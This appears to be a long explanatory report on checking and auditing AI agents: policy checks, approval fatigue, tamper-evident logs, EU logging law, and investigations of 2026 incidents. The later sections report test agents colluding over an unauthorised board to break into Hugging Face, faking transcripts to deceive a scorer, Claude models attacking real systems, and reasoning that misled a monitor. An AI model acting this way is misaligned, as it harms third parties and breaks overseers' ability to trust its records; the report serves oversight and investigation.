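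The policy may also be wrong. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, those for the household robot had 96% precision but 71% recall, so they missed about three hazards in ten. One rule didn't flag putting a kettle full of wine on a stove. Another, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. For the self-driving system, o1 wrote a rule that stopped the car suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

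### False denials

Harmful calls are rare, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. If the check wrongly denies 1% of the 9,990 harmless calls, it makes about 100 wrong denials a day and at most 10 right ones, so at best one denial in eleven is correct. If an employee spends three minutes on each wrong denial, the shop loses about five hours of work a day.

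Auto Mode, Claude Code's judge model, shows how a designer can trade one kind of error for the other. It works in two stages, and the second reconsiders calls that the first has flagged. According to gu-log (2026), Anthropic's tests found that the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the share of harmful actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Applied to the shop's 10,000 calls, those rates would give:

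| Check | Harmful calls stopped | Harmless calls denied | Share of denials that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false denials, no misses | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Auto Mode, first stage only | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Auto Mode, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The second stage lets through about one more harmful call a day and avoids about 800 wrong denials. Most companies would probably accept that for ordinary work, though not for payments.

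The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, about nine of which got through. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend estimating a classifier's failure rate with a confidence bound instead of the raw rate. With nine misses in 52 cases, the 95% upper bound is about 28%.

Small error rates also add up over a session. If an agent makes 50 harmless calls and the check wrongly denies each with probability 0.004, the chance of at least one wrong denial is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer that found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow people down, but the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct.

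### Approval fatigue

When a check is uncertain, the runtime can ask a person, but people stop reading requests when they get too many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites this approval fatigue as a reason for building the judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, though this doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe.

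In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Auto Mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto Mode's block rate stayed the same.

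Having both a person and the judge review every command would hardly have helped. The testers caught only six commands that Auto Mode missed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own code. But this is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

People also avoid being asked for approval. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

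People refuse more often when the question is worth their attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. This supports the shop's policy of asking staff only about refunds above £200.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto Mode. Such production data is rare and valuable, but the difference may not be due to the mode, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

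### Fixed rules and model judges

The best reason to use fixed rules is that persuasion can't change their outcome, as the airline's cancellation gate showed. They also add almost no delay, and an engineer can explain and correct them. For a rule such as "never refund more than the customer paid", a judge model would be slower, more expensive and less reliable.

Judges work better than fixed rules when the danger depends on what the user meant. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. Auto Mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action. A fixed rule could have banned that role, but it would also have blocked an administrator who needed it, and nobody could write a separate rule for every such mismatch.

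A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the cases it is given. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an earlier version of Auto Mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. Auto Mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 that didn't (19.8%), according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the misses were file edits that the judge never reviewed, so better judgement alone wouldn't have caught them. Neither the 81% nor the 89% from Anthropic's study describes ordinary use, because this test was deliberately difficult and the commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous.

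Most systems should use fixed rules to decide the clear cases and a judge to review the rest. Auto Mode already applies users' permission rules before its judge, but ignores any that would let the agent run arbitrary code. Applying the rules first is more secure, because a judge's approval shouldn't override a fixed prohibition.

Combining fixed rules with the judge also reduces false denials. If the rules can safely approve 9,000 of the shop's 10,000 daily calls, such as customers' lookups of their own orders, the judge reviews only 1,000. At a false-denial rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly block about four calls a day instead of 40. The real number would probably be higher because the remaining calls are the difficult ones, but staff would still have few enough cases to read each one properly.

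## Can the record be trusted as evidence?

An agent's record is good evidence if someone who didn't observe the session, and who doesn't trust whoever kept the record, can check it. Few agent records meet that standard, because the software that runs the agent usually writes the only record of what happened.

Suppose the shop's bank asks for proof that every refund in March followed company policy. The shop's log needs four properties:

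- It is complete if it contains every event it is supposed to cover, including any refund the shop would rather forget.
- It is unaltered if each entry still reads as it did when the recorder wrote it.
- It is correctly attributed if it names the right agent, customer and member of staff for each action.
- It is intelligible if an outsider can work out from it what happened and under which rules.

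These are separate properties, and the most common protection, a hash chain, helps with only one of them.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The model's own description of what it did is the weakest evidence. In Li's tests, agents usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action. The harness's log is better because it stores tool results as they arrive, but the system under investigation still produces that log.

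*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. A language model read the source code and had to quote the lines supporting each verdict. A model from another vendor also found no such record.

A session record can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The resulting logs looked orderly, and Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

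Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues took 115 logs and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or invented. They then asked three models and a panel of people whether each log had been altered:

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
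| people (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The researchers refined the alterations until a strong model couldn't pick them out in a side-by-side comparison, so clumsier changes would be easier to spot. The models reading the logs understood them well, though this doesn't show that the logs were accurate. They correctly named the software fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code.

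### A hash chain with three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before. *QCIVET* (2026), which uses hash chains to protect records of quantum computations, gives the standard formula:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the content of the *n*th entry, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. Three entries from the kettle session might look like this, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real 64-character ones:

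| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £600 refund blocked | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | £60 refund allowed | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | £60 paid | 9c07 | e85d |

If someone changes entry 1 to "£600 refund allowed", its hash becomes 71c4. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 3fa1, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. Finding a different text with the hash 3fa1 would hide the edit, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to do that for SHA-256.

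Someone who controls the whole log can more easily put 71c4 into entry 2, recompute that entry's hash, put the new hash into entry 3 and recompute entry 3's hash too. The rebuilt chain is valid, and rebuilding even a million entries would take a computer only seconds.

Deleting the end of the log is easier still. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening tool with a chained log, points out that the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. If someone removes entry 3, the other two still pass verification, and the log no longer shows that the customer was paid.

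A chain also can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, another coding harness, and made aider write false logs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

### Signatures, timestamps and separate storage

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this text. If the harness holds the key, whoever controls the harness can sign a false entry or re-sign a rebuilt chain, so it's better for another component to hold it. In the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft for a shared log, the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own record.

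A signature also identifies a key rather than a person. The verifier in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric can therefore report a record as intact but not trusted, which would be the right verdict when a signature is valid but nobody can identify the signer.

An outside timestamp makes it harder to rebuild the chain later. The shop sends the latest hash, e85d, to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement that it received that hash at 10:05 on Tuesday. The service never receives the log itself. If someone rebuilds the chain on Friday, the final hash will be different, and they can't get a Tuesday timestamp for it.

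Separate storage works in a similar way. The shop regularly gives its latest hash and the number of entries to another party. An auditor later compares them with the log, using the hash to detect a rebuilt chain and the count to detect a shortened one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents an authorisation service for agents, suggests keeping the hash in storage that blocks changes or in a public append-only log.

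The other party has to be independent of the shop. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log run within the operator's trust domain still requires outsiders to trust the operator. If the shop's IT manager can administer both systems, the second one adds little. And if the shop sends its hash only once an hour, someone can still rewrite the entries made since the last one was sent.

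None of these measures changes who writes the entries. Anthropic's Managed Agents, for example, stores its session log outside the harness, but the harness still writes the events to it.

### Finding what was left out

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that protecting the agent's log can't make it complete. Suppose the shop's log contains two authorised refunds. Those may be the only refunds the agent paid, or it may also have paid a third without authorisation and left it out. The log would be identical in both cases, with the same valid hashes and signatures, so anyone who has only this log can't justifiably conclude that every refund was authorised.

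The shop needs a record that neither the agent nor its operators write, and the payment service's statement is a good one. If a refund appears on the statement but not in the log, the log omitted it. A refund that appears only in the log either failed or never happened. The comparison covers only payments, so it can't show whether the log left out part of the customer's message.

Dai and colleagues tested this approach with a ledger that recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs the agent ran. They fixed the rules for comparing the ledger with the log before the test logs existed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. None of the readers did nearly as well, but the researchers ran both the harnesses and the ledger. A company that ran both would have to put them under separate control before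 an outsider could rely on the result.

Sequence numbers can also expose missing entries. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for systems with several agents in which separate recorders observe model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegated work. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap, such as 41 followed by 43. But an action that no recorder observes never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. As with policy checks, a script may have routes that bypass every recorder.

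Some systems don't try to keep a complete record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder that protects the events it receives but explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event will reach it. When a vendor advertises a tamper-proof log, a buyer should ask whether the log is also guaranteed to be complete.

A claim about an agent is much easier to disprove than to support. One refund that clearly broke the policy disproves the shop's claim about March. To support the claim, the shop has to show that its records cover every refund and that each one complied.

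### Was the action authorised?

A log can accurately show that an action happened without showing that anyone had the right to allow it. The shop's policy requires staff approval for refunds above £200. Suppose its log contains the entry "£250 refund paid, approved by Maya". The entry would appear to comply even if Maya had approved only £150, had approved the refund after it was paid, or had no authority to approve refunds. The harness might also have written "approved" because somebody clicked a button while logged in as Maya.

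Zhao gives a hypothetical case of this kind. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. In March, the agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks to confirm in the chat window, and the agent's log records the click. But the firm's policy requires a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorisation server, that names the recipient and the exact attachment. The server's log has no such grant, so if that log is complete, the email broke the policy.

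The case relies on AIMS, a draft identity standard for agents, which says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". However, the minimum audit fields in AIMS include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum without showing what anyone approved.

*Faramesh*'s test for a decision record is whether someone could re-evaluate the decision from it. To show that the decision also carried authority, the record should answer these questions:

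| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Who was acting? | the agent, the person it acted for, and everyone through whom the authority passed |
| What exactly was allowed? | the tool and its full arguments |
| Under which rule? | the policy version, the rule that applied, and the facts the check used |
| Who approved it? | the approver's identity, role, limits and the period in which they could approve |
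| Did the decision come first? | the time of the decision, preferably with an outside timestamp |
| Was the decision carried out? | the enforcement point's report and the tool's result |

Errico requires most of these in a signed receipt for every action, including refused ones. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the full chain of delegation and a report from each enforcement point on whether it carried out its instructions. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats a recorded approval as good evidence only if a reader can verify the approver's identity, role and authority separately.

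An auditor can easily check a decision against the wrong version of the policy. If the shop raises its limit from £200 to £300 in April, an auditor who checks Maya's March refund against the current file will conclude that it never needed approval. *Provable Compliance* (2026) keeps versioned rules so that a later reviewer can see which set produced a decision. *CATP* (2026) copies a fingerprint of the policy into each receipt from the record made at the time, and never recomputes it from the current file. But CATP's receipts can't independently prove that the host computer was trustworthy or did things in the order it recorded.

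If a record is missing, it may be impossible to tell whether an action was authorized. In another part of Zhao's case, the firm lost one hour of the server's log when it moved its storage, so an email from that hour has no surviving grant. Zhao counts the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failing. The shop would likewise be wrong to accuse Maya of skipping an approval when it may have lost the record. Even a perfect record can't show whether she read the request before she approved it.

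### An IETF draft as a worked format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft format for agent logs submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its second version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. It is an individual's draft, not an IETF standard. The IETF's status page for the first version showed that no group had taken it up for publication. AIMS is also unfinished, but it is further along because an IETF working group has adopted it.

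Sharif's format has 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity, the session, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. Three records from the kettle session would contain the following, among other fields:

| Field | £600 refused | £60 allowed | £60 paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| `action_type` | `decision` | `decision` | `tool_call` |
| `record_phase` | `pre_execution` | `pre_execution` | `post_execution` |
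| `outcome` | `denied` | `success` | `success` |
| `action_detail` | "reject", policy v7 | "approve", policy v7 | tool name, hash of the arguments, ID of the record that allowed it |
| `deny_reasons` | `SHOP_ABOVE_SUM_PAID` | – | – |

The `record_phase` field is the draft's most useful idea. A refusal logged only afterwards is no evidence that the check stopped anything, so every refusal must have a record written beforehand. In high-risk systems, so must any action that moves money. But the recorder fills in this field itself, so an outside timestamp on the decision, earlier than the payment service's record of the payment, would be stronger evidence.

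Editing the last record in a chain doesn't break any link, so the draft recommends ending each session with a hash computed over all the links and storing that hash in a separate system. It also recommends that a component other than the agent write the records, except in deployments with little or no verified identity. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing add about 2 milliseconds per record and an outside timestamp adds 50 to 200, so the draft advises requesting timestamps in batches.

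The format's main weakness as evidence is that its records are hard to understand without other data. It forbids storing raw inputs and outputs, and it records a tool's arguments only as a hash. So the third record above wouldn't show whether the shop had paid £60 or £600. In Sharif's example of a £500 transfer, the amount appears only in an optional field for the estimated cost. A company that uses the format therefore needs a second store for the real contents, linked by record ID, and can't replay a session without it.

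### What EU law and the standards require

The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the logs must also record details such as when each use started and ended and who verified the results.

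Two other articles cover retention. Article 19, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), reproduced in full in the European Commission's *Article 26*, places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use such systems. In both cases, other laws, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law requires.

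These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date and places the six-month minimum in Article 12, so companies shouldn't rely on its compliance checklist.

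None of these three provisions mentions replay, hash chains or signatures. A company could comply by keeping a log that it writes itself and no outsider can check. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk anyway, but an agent that filtered job applications probably would be.

More detailed guidance is on the way. According to Zhao, the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. Zhao hadn't been able to read either. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 300-1, a draft on AI documentation, but it covers only datasets and models. It leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no standard field for an approval step or a policy check. A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, concerns evaluation. Drafts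 like these don't legally bind companies.

### Privacy and the right to erasure

A good record of the kettle session contains the customer's name, address and complaint, and is deliberately hard to change. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need and gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as data a company needs for a legal claim. The AI Act doesn't override the GDPR, and the 2026 amendment restates this.

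The first remedy is to redact data before storing it, which works for details that nobody will need, such as card numbers. Replacing data with its hash protects it only if the content is hard to guess, although Sharif describes such hashes as irreversible. There are 100,000 possible refunds from 1p to £1,000, so someone who knows the order number and the format can hash every possibility until one matches. Adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing prevents this.

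A second remedy is to keep personal data out of the chain by storing only IDs and hashes there. The customer's words go in an ordinary database, where the shop can delete them on request. After a deletion, the remaining entries still verify, but nobody can replay the session or find out why the agent asked for £600.

Sharif's format also lets a company replace a whole record with a "tombstone", which notes the reason for the deletion and keeps the original record's hash so that validators will accept the gap. But the next record contains the same hash, so anyone with write access could copy it into a tombstone and pass off a cover-up as a lawful erasure. The system in aiAuthZ handles this better by adding each erasure to the chain as a separate event, though an auditor would also want to see who requested it.

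The third remedy is to encrypt each customer's data with its own key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups that are hard to edit. It fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key or the unencrypted text. One session can also mention several people, such as a customer and the neighbour who took in the parcel, so if each session has a single key, destroying it may erase too much.

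Encryption also limits what an auditor sees. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts event contents by default and can disclose them one event at a time, so the shop could show its bank the disputed refund without revealing the rest of the conversation.

Outside records used to check a log can create privacy problems, because each one is another copy of somebody's data. Zhao therefore recommends that a second record keep only the fields needed to test the claim. To check refunds, for example, a shop needs the order number, amount, time and approval, but not the customer's complaint.

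## What have session records shown investigators?

Session records let investigators establish what agents did in two sets of serious security incidents in 2026, often command by command. The records were much weaker evidence of why the agents did it, and some went unread for months.

### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, which the test's developers hadn't intended. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

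The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had two main records:

- a copy of the agents' main message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up over 70,000 messages and files
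- about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and often many millions of tokens long

Comparing the transcripts with the board let the investigators measure how much the transcripts were missing. By their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took 15 messages about Hugging Face from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three of the messages came from agents in those transcripts, though OpenAI later found six. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 of 100 random messages, and the agent that likely wrote six more. Without the board, they might have thought the first set covered most of what happened.

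The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. It started from points where the time appeared in a transcript, for example because an agent ran a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, METR hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours.

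### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

The three investigators couldn't read all this themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. The investigators then checked what they could by hand.

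The reading agents wrote over a thousand pages and made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one attacking agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious code change labelled as diagnostics, and the reading agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it deliberately misled investigators.

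The main facts are still well supported. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agents' motive is less certain. They had already worked out how to produce correct flags, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability. OpenAI hadn't set up that check. The reading agents classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They labeled the main motive as learning how the scoring worked for about 60 agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often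 hard to tell apart.

### A transcript the agents wanted to falsify

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to alter what the transcripts showed. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. An earlier search for deception had missed this behavior. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

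As far as METR could tell, no agent altered an entry that OpenAI had already stored. The agents could edit some logs inside their containers, but OpenAI recorded the real transcripts separately. Keeping the transcripts where agents couldn't reach them seems to have protected past entries, but new entries could still be false once an agent controlled the component that ran its commands.

Ordinary faults also damaged the record. When a container reset, the transcript lost the agent's recent activity, so an estimated 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board is missing. METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Something outside the sessions probably ended them, and a session's own log may not record an outside cause.

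The terms of the investigation left other gaps. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the software store and could have changed or deleted messages, though METR thinks it unlikely that they did. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, nothing OpenAI removed mattered to the conclusions.

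### Anthropic's two readings of the same transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs of security tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them:

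- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

Isolation failed first, because a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the misconfiguration. There was also little policy to enforce, because the prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits and Anthropic had turned off its usual cyber safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

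However, an open connection doesn't fully explain these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

In July, Anthropic judged that its three incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because Claude repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its recorded reasoning. In September, Anthropic revised this judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

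In an experiment on the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic showed each tool result, without the rest of the session, to a separate copy of the model. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment only three times, in about 1% of its actions. At one point it remarked that PyPI's bot protection looked like the real internet, but one action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

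Anthropic also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan and let the model continue from there. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said it was real, or at least hedged, from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of those continuations.

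Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. A record showing that the company had existed for years only reduced how often the model engaged with the company's systems from about 69% to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. Someone reading only the list of commands might have attributed both attacks to the same cause.

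A transcript is good evidence that something happened once, but it can't show how likely it was. In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from the research model's transcript because the model, its newest, had stopped by itself. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts.

These experiments have their own weaknesses. In the longer continuations, a Claude model simulated the tool results, and a model also graded most of the outcomes. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, which depend less on the grader's standards.

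### What recorded reasoning can't settle

Recorded reasoning is text that the model wrote before acting, and it may leave out what determined the action. The model can also write different things depending on who it expects to read them. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 session to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. That share rose to 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found hints of unspoken doubt about the simulation, but it calls these results inconclusive.

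Reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as a person. Anthropic ran two of its monitors on the stored transcripts to see what they would have caught. One was Auto Mode, which reviews Claude Code's actions. Anthropic doesn't use Auto Mode in these tests. The other was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts but doesn't block actions.

| Model in the incident | Actions Auto Mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
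|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | would probably have missed the incident, flagging about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | would have caught it, flagging about 50% of actions during the attack |
| internal research model | 7% | would have caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

Mythos 5's reasoning led the offline monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, seems better than always hiding the reasoning, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model without it.

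Records of tests raise another problem, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In all the harmful runs, the model had treated some part of the situation as fake. This time the model was right, so the figures may overstate the harm these models would do to real targets. Tests could also understate harm, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual.

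Session records also don't show how training produced a behaviour. To investigate that, Anthropic had to examine its training runs and compare versions of the model. It found no single root cause, but concluded that leaving out some alignment exercises had probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

### Logs that nobody read

Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. The July search had missed a group of transcripts, which staff found only while collecting material for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its target unreachable by mistake and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. The model then broke into a third party's system, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. An alert on failed attempts to quit might have led someone to intervene sooner.

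Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but the affected organisations needed the warning months earlier. The two that Anthropic had managed to reach by its July report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

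Reading session records promptly can change what a company does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures.

How many sessions a company monitors depends on which ones it counts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was unmonitored, but that figure doesn't cover every training run or test. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) says that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning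 run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. This statement is more useful than a percentage of traffic, though it doesn't cover weaker models.

### What investigators should receive

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) was an early argument for keeping logs of agents' activity so that investigators could trace harm to its source. It also said that investigators might have to combine the logs of several agents, as METR later did on a large scale.

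*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what companies should provide to investigators: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. It recommends that companies include some of this in every incident report and keep the rest in case an investigator asks, since items such as users' prompts are sensitive. The paper also covers what an investigator would need to reconstruct or simulate an incident.

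*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that a report should describe the agent's tools, its effects on the operating system and any delegation of work. In the Hugging Face case, nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. A report that gave only OpenAI's original instructions to each agent would have left out this delegation.

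METR has proposed going further. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Its work at OpenAI was of the narrower kind:

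| Material | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| transcripts with raw reasoning | about 1,300, covering over 90% of activity on the main board |
| times of individual actions | only 20, supplied to check its estimates |
| staff who knew the systems | detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| OpenAI's stored data | only what it requested and OpenAI supplied |
| the main model, to question or rerun | no access, because OpenAI had deactivated it |
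| training history | outside the agreed scope |

The most serious gap is probably the missing model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents and which METR could study only through transcripts. Anthropic changed its mind about its own incidents largely because it could rerun the models involved. Companies have good reason to shut down a dangerous model, but they could keep a secure copy for investigators to query. In September, Anthropic said it had signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

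### Has anyone published a true replay?

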